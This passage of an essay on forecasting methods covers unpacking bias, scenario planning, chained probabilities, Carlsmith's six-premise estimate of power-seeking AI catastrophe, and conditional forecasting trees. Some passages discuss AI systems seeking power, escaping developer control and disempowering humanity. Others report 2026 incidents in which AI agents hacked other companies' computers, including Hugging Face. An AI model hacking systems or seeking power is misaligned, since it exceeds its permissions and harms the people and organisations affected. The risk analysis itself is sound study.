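Tetlock and Lebow also ran experiments to test whether imagining alternatives could make experts less certain. In one, experts estimated how likely a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis had been at successive points in the crisis. Plotted over time, these estimates form an inevitability curve, which reaches 100% when the crisis ends. The experts also estimated how likely a more violent ending had still been, which gives an impossibility curve that falls to zero. Every possible ending was either peaceful or more violent, so the two curves should add up to 100% at each point.

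Experts in the control group gave a single probability for all the violent endings together. The other experts gave a probability for each of six kinds of violent ending, which differed in details such as how far the fighting spread and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. Splitting a possibility into detailed parts like this is called unpacking, and it raised the total probability they gave to violence.

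Another experiment asked when the West's domination of the world had become inevitable. There too, unpacking the alternatives made them seem more likely in total. Tetlock and Lebow conclude that experts don't reason about the past entirely from theory, since many surprised themselves when they worked through a particular what-if. But the more effort experts put into exploring alternative histories, the greater the risk that they would assign too much probability to too many of them.

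Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, offers an explanation. On this theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and they compare how much support comes to mind for each description. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for its alternative B, the judged probability of A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

People usually think of more support for an event when it is described in more detail. If A consists of A₁ and A₂, then the support for A, written s(A), is at most s(A₁) + s(A₂), and often less. Tversky and Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

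A forecaster's probabilities can total more than 100%, as in this example with invented figures. She gives peace a support of 8 and violence, described in general terms, a support of 2, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. She then considers two kinds of violence. Once she pictures each kind, it has a support of 1.5, against 8.5 for "any other ending", so its probability is 1.5/10, or 15%. Adding both kinds to the 80% for peace gives 110%.

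A total above 100% shows that at least one estimate is too high, but not which one. The estimates for the unpacked violent outcomes might be exaggerated, or the experts in the control group might have neglected real dangers. Nobody can rerun the events of October 1962 to find out, but researchers can score such judgements in simulated worlds.

The forecasts in *Expert Political Judgment* provide a better test, because their outcomes are known. Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas. Foxes were generally more accurate. In one exercise, experts first forecast whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities added up to 100%. They then judged a large set of branches that combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of acrimony. Collins reports that these probabilities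 added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes.

The foxes were therefore the most swayed, which fits Tetlock and Lebow's warning about exploring too many other worlds. Foxes can see how many different things might happen, which helps with an ordinary forecast but misleads them when someone gives them a long list of possibilities. Making their probabilities add up to 100% again didn't restore their original answers, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. The exercise also did little to make the hedgehogs more open-minded.

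A single story can also mislead. In 1982, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned professional forecasters at a conference, and they reported the results in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Some forecasters judged how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Others judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, since it is one of the ways the first could happen. But the typical estimate was 0.47% for the second and 0.14% for the first. The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations, and a plausible reason can make a story seem more likely even though it makes the story more specific. An AI scenario in which each step explains the next can seem more likely than it is for the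 same reason.

### Whether scenarios improve judgement

Advocates of scenario planning often say it reduces overconfidence. In *Multiple scenario development*, Schoemaker (1993) tested this claim in two experiments. Business students forecast quantities relevant to issues they chose, such as market share or profit margin, and gave a range around each forecast. Their ranges were wider after they worked with scenarios. Schoemaker suggests that scenarios counter one bias with another. Detailed stories seem more likely than they should, which can lead people who are too sure of one future to take others seriously.

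Three years later, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found the opposite. They asked psychology students to forecast figures such as the world's population and the murder rate in Chicago 50 years ahead. Students who read at least one scenario were more confident than a control group that read none. Schoemaker had no control group, so other parts of his exercise could have widened the ranges. But his students also knew more about their subjects, and scenarios may affect people differently when they already know about the subject.

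In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues studied the question outside the classroom, in workshops for three American transport agencies. The agencies were considering real investments, such as ports, roads and railway lines, over a 30-year horizon. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners.

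Before seeing any scenario, each expert in the first two workshops said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of several scenarios. Each group read and discussed its scenario, then voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future. The experts answered the original questions again, heard the other groups' conclusions over the afternoon, and answered a third time.

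Many individual judgements changed, but average confidence barely did. At an ocean port, the experts assessed 15 investments and had changed 198 of their 285 judgements by the end of the day. Average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after. At a state transport department, 55% of judgements changed, again with no clear overall shift in confidence.

Considering a single scenario tended to shift experts' judgements towards investments that suited it. After the morning session at the port, 63% of the changed judgements about investments that were useful in the expert's scenario became more favourable, and 69% of those about investments that were wasteful in it became less favourable. These figures probably overstate the scenario's influence, because the researchers used the same experts' votes to classify the investments. An expert who had come to like a railway line would both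 vote it useful and recommend it. Experts who began the day certain of a judgement changed it about half as often as average.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, measured a change that matters more for planning. Twenty-seven experts chose between four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure, ranging from committing to specific projects to setting aside money for later decisions. They chose the least flexible strategy 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% of the time after considering several scenarios. None of the workshops had a control group, so a day of discussion with well-informed colleagues might have had some of the same effects without any scenarios. A preference for flexibility also isn't always an improvement, since a port that urgently needs a new rail link may lose a lot by delaying the commitment.

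Adding an opposite scenario doesn't necessarily restore balance. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand and a stock market index, assuming either a best case or a worst case. People who had seen both cases made more extreme forecasts, lower for the worst case and higher for the best, even though reading about one case doesn't change what would happen in the other. A reader of *AI 2027* might similarly find its race ending bleaker after reading its slowdown ending.

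Unlike these experiments, *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) measured whether scenarios made forecasts more accurate. It used forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test by a given date. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to training that took less than an hour.

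The training had two versions in the first year. One taught people to use comparison classes (sets of similar past cases), average several estimates, look for statistical models, and watch for common biases. The other taught scenario thinking. Its trainees learned to make their probabilities add up correctly, question assumptions, identify the main causes, and imagine the best and worst cases before giving a range. It also warned them against overcorrecting.

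Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a person gave and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a fully confident forecast of the wrong outcome scores 2. In the first year, untrained forecasters averaged 0.42 and both trained groups averaged 0.38. On a question with two possible answers, this is like giving the right answer a probability of 56% instead of 54%. The researchers summarize the improvement as 6% to 11% across the four years, although it was 12% in the second year, when they combined the two versions of the training.

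This is a small gain, but the lessons took each forecaster less than an hour. The researchers included only people who had answered more than 30 questions, so the results could partly reflect who stayed in the tournament. They also tested the lessons together, so they can't say how much each one contributed.

Scenario training did as well as probability training in the tournaments, yet the scenario exercise on Canada made the foxes less accurate. A likely reason is that the trainees had learned that probabilities must add up to 100% and used best and worst cases to check a forecast on one question, while the experts on Canada had to assign a probability to every branch in a long list. Scenarios seem safer as a way to find reasons than as a list of outcomes to assign probabilities to.

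### Correcting a forecast step by step

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether any leading American AI company will stop training its most capable models for at least 90 days in a row before the end of 2029. Her probabilities in this example are invented.

She should start from comparable cases, before she considers any particular story. OpenAI's two stoppages in 2026 lasted about two weeks and 11 days, and Anthropic has announced a delay of at least six weeks, so none has yet reached 90 days. Stops in other industries have lasted longer. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes, but they already had the legal power to do so and could inspect the aircraft. She decides that long stops are possible but unusual for a company with strong rivals.

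The evidence for this step comes from the last year of the tournaments, when trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which lessons they had used. Forecasts that cited comparison classes had an average standardized score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 for forecasts that cited none of the lessons (lower is better). The people who used comparison classes may have been better forecasters already, so the lesson probably explains only part of the difference.

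Chang and colleagues also apply the idea to the claim, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Only about 13% of the world's countries had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and about 17% of those in the Middle East did. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so analysts had good reason to estimate a probability above 17%. But an analyst who starts at 17% has to explain each step towards near-certainty. The researchers found no record that the analysts had considered such a figure.

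Next, she should ask the question both ways. Suppose she first puts the chance of a 90-day stop at 35%, and the next day puts the chance that every company gets through 2029 without one at 75%. These add up to 110%. When she compares her reasons, she finds that she thought mostly about accidents on the first day and mostly about competition on the second. She considers them together and settles on 30% for a stop and 70% for no stop.

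Tetlock and Lebow similarly define good judgement as balancing the intuitions from asking what made the actual outcome happen against those from asking what could have prevented it. In an earlier experiment, *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people judged their own accuracy better after writing down reasons why their preferred answer might be wrong. Writing down reasons in its favour had little effect. Averaging several people's forecasts also helps. In Tetlock's data, the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat about 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors partly cancelled out.

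She then splits the possibility of a stop by cause, to check that she hasn't missed one, and makes the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to 100%.

| Outcome by the end of 2029 | First answer | After removing overlap | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company stops by its own choice after an accident | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| The government orders a stop | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Companies agree to stop together | 9% | 9% | 6% |
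| A company stops because someone stole its model | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| A company runs short of chips, power or money | 9% | 9% | 6% |
| A company stops for any other reason | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| No company stops for 90 days | 70% | 70% | 64% |
| Total | 130% | 124% | 100% |

Part of the excess is double counting, because she had put an accident that leads to a government order in both of the first two rows. She decides to classify each stop by who made the decision and to count only the first stop if there are several. This removes six percentage points.

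The total is still 124%. The quickest fix is to divide every figure by 1.24, but that would raise the chance of a stop from 30% to 44%, largely because she split that outcome into six parts and left the other whole. If she also split "no company stops" into three parts and the total for those three rose to 100%, the same method would put the chance of a stop at 35%, so her answer would depend on how she split the outcomes.

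She instead checks the list for causes she hadn't considered when she said 30%, and finds that she had forgotten a company might run short of chips, power or money. She now gives the other five causes 45% in total, up from 30%, so unpacking seems to have inflated them by half. If it inflated the new cause equally, its 9% should be 6%. Adding that to her original 30% makes the chance of a stop 36%, and she reduces each cause by a third to match.

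This correction assumes that her original 30% was about right for the causes she had in mind. If the list also reminds her of a fact she had overlooked, such as a bill that would let regulators suspend training, she can raise that row further. But she should be able to name the fact, because support theory predicts that a cause will seem more likely to her once she has pictured it, whether or not it is.

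Next, she should imagine that her forecast has failed and explain why. She pretends it is January 2030 and people disagree about whether any company stopped. She remembers that OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run in August 2026 while smaller runs went ahead. If a company did that for 90 days, her question wouldn't have a clear answer, so she changes it to require all training of the company's most capable models to stop.

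This exercise, often called a pre-mortem, is popular with planners, but the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests. In *Back to the Future* (1989), Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave longer explanations, with more specific events, when they treated an outcome as certain. Placing it in the past rather than the future made little difference. The experiments studied how people explain events and don't show that the exercise improves forecasts. It could also bias a forecast. Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviews evidence that explaining how something could happen makes people more confident that it will. Collins gives a similar warning about pre-mortems, based on how the Canadian exercise affected the foxes. A forecaster should therefore use the imagined failure to find missing causes and unclear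 wording, and change her probability only if she finds one.

Finally, she should record the forecast before the event, with the date, the exact question and her main reasons. Fischhoff and Beyth's students misremembered their own probabilities, and she probably would too. She should also write down what she would learn from each possible result, because people tend to learn too little from surprises. Tetlock calculated how much experts should have lowered their confidence in their theories when events contradicted them. Foxes lowered theirs by about 59% of that amount, and hedgehogs by only 19%.

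The forecaster should also record what will count as a near miss. She might decide now that a stop of 80 to 89 days would count but a proposal to stop, however serious, would not. In 2030 she can then apply the same rule to her own forecast and to those of people who disagreed with her.

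## Putting probabilities on the branches

The forecaster who put the chance of a 90-day stop at 36% had one question to answer, but most forecasts about AI combine several. For example, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence only if the two governments sign it, keep to it and control enough chips for it to matter. The forecaster can use two rules to combine the probabilities of these conditions.

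### Multiplying and averaging

The chain rule gives the probability that every step in a series happens. She multiplies the probability of the first step by the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The other rule averages over branches. If Y is the outcome and X is an event that may or may not happen first, then

P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) + P(not X) × P(Y | not X).

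As an invented example, suppose a forecaster thinks a verified deal by 2029 is 10% likely. She gives superintelligence before 2035 a 30% chance with a deal and a 60% chance without one. Her overall probability is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 57%. Because these are conditional forecasts, the 30-point gap between them isn't necessarily the effect a deal would have.

If five steps each have an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or 33%. But people often estimate each step on its own, and then the chance that all five happen depends on how the steps are related.

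| How the five steps are related | Chance that all five happen |
|---|---|
| One step always fails, and never more than one | 0% |
| The steps are independent | 33% |
| A shared cause makes every step 95% likely or every step 65% likely, with equal chances | 44% |
| They all succeed or all fail | 80% |

Steps often share a cause. Two governments that trust each other enough to sign a deal are also more likely to let inspectors in. In the third row, each success is evidence that the shared cause is favourable, so each step is more likely once the earlier ones have succeeded. The probabilities of the five steps are then about 80%, 83%, 85%, 88% and 90%, which multiply to about 44%.

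### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind in the AI debate is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first made public in April 2021), he estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defined an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He focused on AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research or hacking.

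| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Chance that the chain breaks here |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 35% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 13% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 31% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7% |
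| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 8% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% |

The product of the six probabilities is about 5%.

Carlsmith knew that long chains of probabilities had been criticized. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI, had described a "multiple stage fallacy", and the programmer Jeff Kaufman quoted and answered him in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky complained that people multiply unconditional probabilities, or don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. He said they also overlook other routes to the same outcome. And because they avoid very high and very low probabilities, he argued, anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by listing enough stages.

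One of Yudkowsky's examples was a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver was picturing the Trump of 2015 at every stage. A Trump who had already won several contests would be a stronger candidate than Silver had thought. If his chances at the six stages were 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% (invented figures), the product would be 14%. Trump won the nomination, but a single result can't show which figure was better.

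Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his figures were already conditional, and that he saw only one realistic route to revival. He agreed that it is hard to fully imagine the earlier stages, but still thinks that estimating in stages is better than making a single guess. He notes that businesses predict sales fairly well by multiplying together the shares of customers who get through each step of a purchase. This is weak support for using the method on AI, because a shop can count thousands of customers at every step.

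Carlsmith's figures are conditional too, and recent events give some idea of whether he adjusted them enough. By 2026 AI agents could plan and carry out attacks on other companies' computers. Raising the first two premises to 95% each and leaving the rest alone gives 9%, but the later premises should be reconsidered too. Such systems have arrived decades before 2070, which leaves less time to make them safe and could raise the third premise. The fourth could fall, because one of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting it was that smaller accidents would come first and people might respond to them. Someone who supposed in 2021 that the first two premises were true would have found it hard to imagine these circumstances.

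The effect of omitted routes to catastrophe is easier to test. Carlsmith calls his product a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, for example, or deploy one by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Suppose a catastrophe still has a 1% chance if the first premise is false, and a 3% chance if the first is true but the second, third or fourth is false. This adds 1.9 points, for a total of about 7%, which matches his adjustment. If those chances are 3% and 10% instead, the total is 11%, and more than half of the risk comes from the omitted routes. These chances are invented, but anyone who objects to the omissions can substitute her own.

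He also tried to test whether the number of premises had lowered his answer. He rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He admits that this doesn't prove much, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. A better test would give the long version to some people and the short version to others. Asking only about the conclusion can also bias the answer, because people may forget how many things it requires.

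*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out the opposite mistake. An argument is disjunctive if any one of several routes is enough for its conclusion. If five independent routes to a disaster each have a 3% chance, the chance of at least one is 14%. Someone who is reluctant to go as low as 3% and gives each route 10% gets 41%. The routes may also share a requirement. If all five require an AI system to escape its developer's control, and the chance of that is 20%, the chance of disaster by these routes can't be more than 20%, however many she lists.

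The objection is therefore a sound warning about the inputs, but it doesn't show that multiplying is wrong. The 5% estimates the risk from one route, so a forecaster who wants the total risk has to add the others. She should also estimate the total directly before looking at the product. If the two figures differ a lot, she can look for the stage or route responsible.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He gave only the new total, but raising both of his 40% figures to 60% would produce 12%. Other people's later estimates vary far more. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median expert in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. In the paper's own study, a group of worried experts averaged 17% and a group of skilled general forecasters averaged 0.25%. These figures aren't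 directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because people could lose power permanently without going extinct, and because his estimate runs only to 2070.

### Choosing which branches to forecast

A forecaster can't ask about everything that might affect an outcome, so she needs to know which questions she would learn the most from. The dramatic events people tend to suggest are often so unlikely that she learns almost nothing by watching for them.

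Suppose an outcome has a 10% chance, and indicator A has a 20% chance of happening. If A happens, the outcome's probability rises to 30%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 5%. Indicator B has only a 1% chance of happening, but it would raise the probability to 90%. If B doesn't happen, the probability falls only to about 9.2%. Both sets of figures average out to 10%, as the second rule requires.

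She can compare the indicators by how much each would improve her forecast. The error of a forecast is its distance from 1 if the outcome happens and from 0 if it doesn't. If her probability p is right, her expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 10%. (This is half the Brier score, which counts the error on both possible answers.) Once she learns whether A has happened, her expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 0.0475, or 0.080, so A reduces it by 0.010. The same calculation for B gives a reduction of 0.0065.

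It helps to ask how much of the outcome's probability comes from each event. A and the outcome happen together 6% of the time, which is 60% of the cases in which the outcome happens. B accounts for only 9% of those cases. A rare event can still be worth watching if it accounts for most of the risk.

Mutual information is an alternative measure. It starts from the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question, in bits:

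H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty, and an outcome with a 10% chance has 0.469 bits. The mutual information between an indicator and the outcome is the amount by which she expects the answer to reduce this uncertainty:

I(Y; X) = H(P(Y)) − [P(X) × H(P(Y | X)) + P(not X) × H(P(Y | not X))].

| Indicator | Chance | Outcome if it happens | Outcome if it doesn't | Reduction in squared error | Mutual information |
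|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 5% | 0.010 | 0.064 bits |
| B | 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 0.0065 | 0.026 bits |
| C | 50% | 20% | 0% | 0.010 | 0.108 bits |

Both measures rank A above B. C reduces squared error by exactly as much as A does but has much more mutual information, because a "no" would rule the outcome out completely. Someone deciding whether to prepare for a catastrophe may care a great deal about the difference between 5% and zero, and if so, she should prefer mutual information. If a few percentage points wouldn't change what she does, squared error is simpler and good enough.

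Neither measure accounts for timing. An answer that comes in 2070 is no use to a minister who has to decide in 2030. An indicator can also score well because it is almost identical to the outcome, so *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* rules out indicators whose criteria overlap with the outcome's. Its code for calculating mutual information uses base-10 logarithms, so the results it reports as bits are about 3.3 times too small. This error doesn't affect the ranking of indicators.

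The same post describes a small contest at a forecasting conference in 2023. Half the room suggested indicators for hard questions, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half made forecasts to judge how informative these indicators were, along with others from a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task, without knowing which came from the model. On average, they found the model's indicators more informative. The contest was too small to be conclusive, but GPT-3.5 was already an old model then, and finding good questions takes enough work that help would be useful.

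### The conditional trees study

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Philip Tetlock helped found, tried to find informative questions about AI risk more systematically. Its researchers used conditional trees, small networks of forecasting questions in which each answer changes the probability of a final outcome. Here the outcome was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

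Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records. Each interview lasted about an hour. Interviewees first gave a probability of extinction, then suggested events that were at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would make them much more worried. They chose the best event and said what their probability of extinction would be if it happened. They repeated this for two later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. The researchers offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions.

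Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events like indicator B. The interviewers admit that they should have asked how likely each event was, since nobody can work out how informative a question is without knowing this. A team of writers then turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems will do something such as preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

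Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers chose a short list using these quick judgements and ratings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, and the superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question on it. In all, they gave careful forecasts on 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts also answered three or six questions each.

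McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by its mutual information, as a percentage of the maximum any question could provide. For a forecaster at 10%, the maximum is 0.469 bits, so indicator A would score 14% and B about 6%. Percentages make it possible to compare people who start from very different probabilities. Someone who is almost sure that extinction won't happen has little uncertainty to remove, so all her scores in bits would be tiny.

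| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the response does little good | 6.3% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system by 2050 because it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
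| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and demonstrably aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| A computer passes a demanding Turing test by 2030 (from the forecasting sites) | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher with the superforecasters than all ten of the popular ones. Among questions about 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but with so few questions this could be chance (p = 0.10).

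The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers mostly chose the best of their own 75 questions but chose the sites' questions for their popularity. People often forecast a question because they enjoy it or care about the answer, not because they would learn something about extinction from it. The researchers also drew two of their own questions at random from the bottom half of the list. The superforecasters gave these 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the popular questions. The study therefore shows that interviews followed by careful selection can produce good questions, but not that a typical interview question is better than those already on the sites.

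One person can also have a large effect on an average of eight. The question about AI keeping people from voting or travelling scored 3.6% mainly because of one superforecaster, for whom it scored 25%. That forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The event therefore accounted for half of the forecaster's total probability of extinction (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). For the other seven, the question's average score was about 0.5%. With that lower score, the interview questions about 2030 would still be about six times as informative as the popular ones, so the main result doesn't depend on one person's answer.

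It is hard to say more than that about individual questions, because no difference between any two of them was statistically significant. Only four to six experts answered each one, and most had a professional interest in AI risk. All the experts were worried about extinction and all the superforecasters who rated the questions were sceptical, so the study can't separate the effects of expertise from those of worry. The superforecasters also weren't very consistent. In the one-minute round, everyone who rated the question about deep learning revenue found it completely uninformative, but it came second among the 2030 questions in the longer survey.

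Wording may also matter. The experts thought extinction would be about twice as likely if AI systems had kept many people from voting or travelling. A reader asked the institute why such a warning wouldn't frighten governments into acting and reduce the risk. The researchers replied that the sample was tiny and that this kind of warning might not provoke much of a response. In a separate project, a similar group of worried participants expected warnings involving mass deaths to lower the risk.

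Anyone can now forecast some of these questions in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that includes the question about extinction, four of the most informative indicators, and the probability of extinction with and without each one. A better test will come when the 2030 questions have answers and the researchers can see whether the forecasters change their minds by as much as they said they would.

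Events in 2026 may have come close to resolving the question about power-seeking early. The question is whether developers will try to disable or destroy a system that cost over $5 million after it does something like hacking or spreading copies of itself. The superforecasters gave this a 38% chance by 2050, and the experts 54%. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI later stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after another incident. Whether a temporary stop counts as disabling a system depends on how strictly one reads the question. If it does, the question was resolved 24 years before its deadline. The tree has only one probability for "yes by 2050", but a "yes" in 2026 is probably more informative than a "yes" in 2049 would be.

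### How a tree goes wrong

When branches overlap, a forecaster can count the same evidence more than once. Taken one at a time, four of the study's best indicators multiplied the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk by 13, 1.9, 23 and 2.4 on average. Someone who treated them as independent evidence would multiply the risk by about 1,400 if all four happened, which would turn 0.25% into an impossible 350%. When the researchers asked about all four together, the combined forecast rose by a factor of only 10.7. Part of the gap comes from the way the researchers averaged people's answers, but much of the evidence also overlaps, since an AI system that has killed a million people has probably sought power already.

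Asking about combinations directly, as the researchers did, solves this problem, but the work grows quickly. Four yes-or-no indicators have 16 combinations, and ten have 1,024. For each combination, the forecaster must estimate how likely it is and how likely the outcome would be if it happened. In practice she can seldom manage more than three or four indicators, so she should drop any that provide much the same information as another.

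Trees can also leave out branches. The study's interviews usually followed a path of worsening news, so most of the trees include little about what would make extinction less likely. A list of scenarios needs an "other" branch to cover everything it leaves out, but one is enough. Kaufman's first estimate for cryonics had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing.

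A third fault is incoherent conditionals, which contradict the forecaster's other probabilities. If she gives an outcome a 10% chance, she can't also say that X has a 40% chance and would raise the outcome's chance to 30%, because X and the outcome would then have a 12% chance of happening together. The superforecasters often made this mistake at first, and the survey software prompted them to revise their answers.

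Less obvious contradictions appear only when she fills in both branches. Suppose she says 10% overall, but 20% if X happens and 8% if it doesn't, and she gives X a 40% chance. The weighted average of the branches is about 13%. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a similar move from 10% to 13% as progress, since thinking about the indicator helped the forecaster clarify her view. That may be true, but picturing a branch can also make it seem more likely, so she should look for the reason her estimate rose before accepting the new figure.

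The post also suggests leaving such contradictions in when scoring a question, on the grounds that a question that changed her mind must be informative. This confuses the benefit of thinking about a question with the benefit of learning its answer. If she says 10% at first and then 13% whether X happens or not, X is irrelevant, but the post's formula still gives it a positive score. She should make her figures consistent before calculating the score.

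The last fault is false precision. Small errors compound in a long chain. If a forecaster sets each of six probabilities at four-fifths of its correct value, their product will be about a quarter of what it should be. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". A forecaster can test her own tree by changing one figure at a time and reporting the resulting range along with the total.

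Averaging several people's answers can hide errors of this kind. Suppose one forecaster thinks X is 90% likely and gives the outcome a 1% chance if X happens. Another thinks X is 10% likely and gives the outcome a 50% chance if X happens. Their probabilities that both will happen are 0.9% and 5%, which average about 3%. But averaging their answers to each question first and then multiplying gives 50% × 25.5%, or about 13%, far higher than either forecaster believes. McCaslin and colleagues averaged the two kinds of answer separately when they built the superforecasters' combined tree, so its totals may not match what the forecasters themselves thought. It is safer to work out each person's tree in full and average only the final probabilities.

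## Estimating what a choice would change

A forecaster who works through a tree may find that catastrophe is more likely if governments put strict limits on AI than if they don't. As with the deal in *AI 2040*, that may be because governments act only when AI already looks dangerous, rather than because limits do harm.

The figures in this illustration are invented. AI has a 30% chance of being hard to make safe and a 70% chance of being easy. Governments adopt strict limits in 60% of the worlds where it is hard and 10% of the worlds where it is easy. Limits halve the risk of catastrophe, from 40% to 20% in hard worlds and from 2% to 1% in easy ones. The table shows what happens in 1,000 such worlds.

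| Kind of world | Number of worlds | Risk in each | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, with limits | 180 | 20% | 36 |
| Easy, with limits | 70 | 1% | 0.7 |
| Hard, without limits | 120 | 40% | 48 |
| Easy, without limits | 630 | 2% | 12.6 |

Catastrophe occurs in 36.7 of the 250 worlds with limits (14.7%) and in 60.6 of the 750 worlds without them (8.1%). A minister who compared these two conditional forecasts would conclude that limits nearly double the risk.

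To estimate the effect of limits, we have to impose them in all 1,000 worlds. The 300 hard worlds then have 60 catastrophes and the 700 easy ones have 7, so the risk is 6.7%. If we instead forbid limits in all the worlds, the hard ones have 120 catastrophes and the easy ones have 14, so the risk is 13.4%. Limits therefore halve the risk, but the minister would have concluded that they raise it.

The conditional forecasts mislead her because the worlds with limits are more often hard ones, where AI is difficult to make safe. Hard worlds make up 72% of the worlds with limits (180 out of 250) but only 16% of the worlds without limits (120 out of 750). The difficulty of making AI safe is therefore a confounder, meaning that it affects both the choice and the outcome.

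Confounding can also make a useless policy look good. Dynomight notes in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that people with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels also tend to be thinner and richer and to smoke less, and randomized trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, gives an invented example in which a choice with no effect looks harmful. Making Hillary Clinton president would leave the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States at 2/7, but the chance given that she wins is 1/3, because whether Kim Jong-Un still rules North Korea affects both the election and the attack.

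### Correcting for the common cause

If the forecaster knows what the common cause is, she can condition on it. She estimates the risk with limits in hard worlds and in easy worlds, then weights each answer by how common that kind of world is overall:

P(Y | do(X)) = P(hard) × P(Y | X, hard) + P(easy) × P(Y | X, easy).

This formula uses P(hard), which is 30%, while an ordinary conditional forecast uses P(hard | X), which is 72%. The 60% and 10% chances that governments adopt limits don't appear in the formula. Those chances matter a lot for predicting what will happen, but someone who understands the politics of AI perfectly may still not know what limits would achieve.

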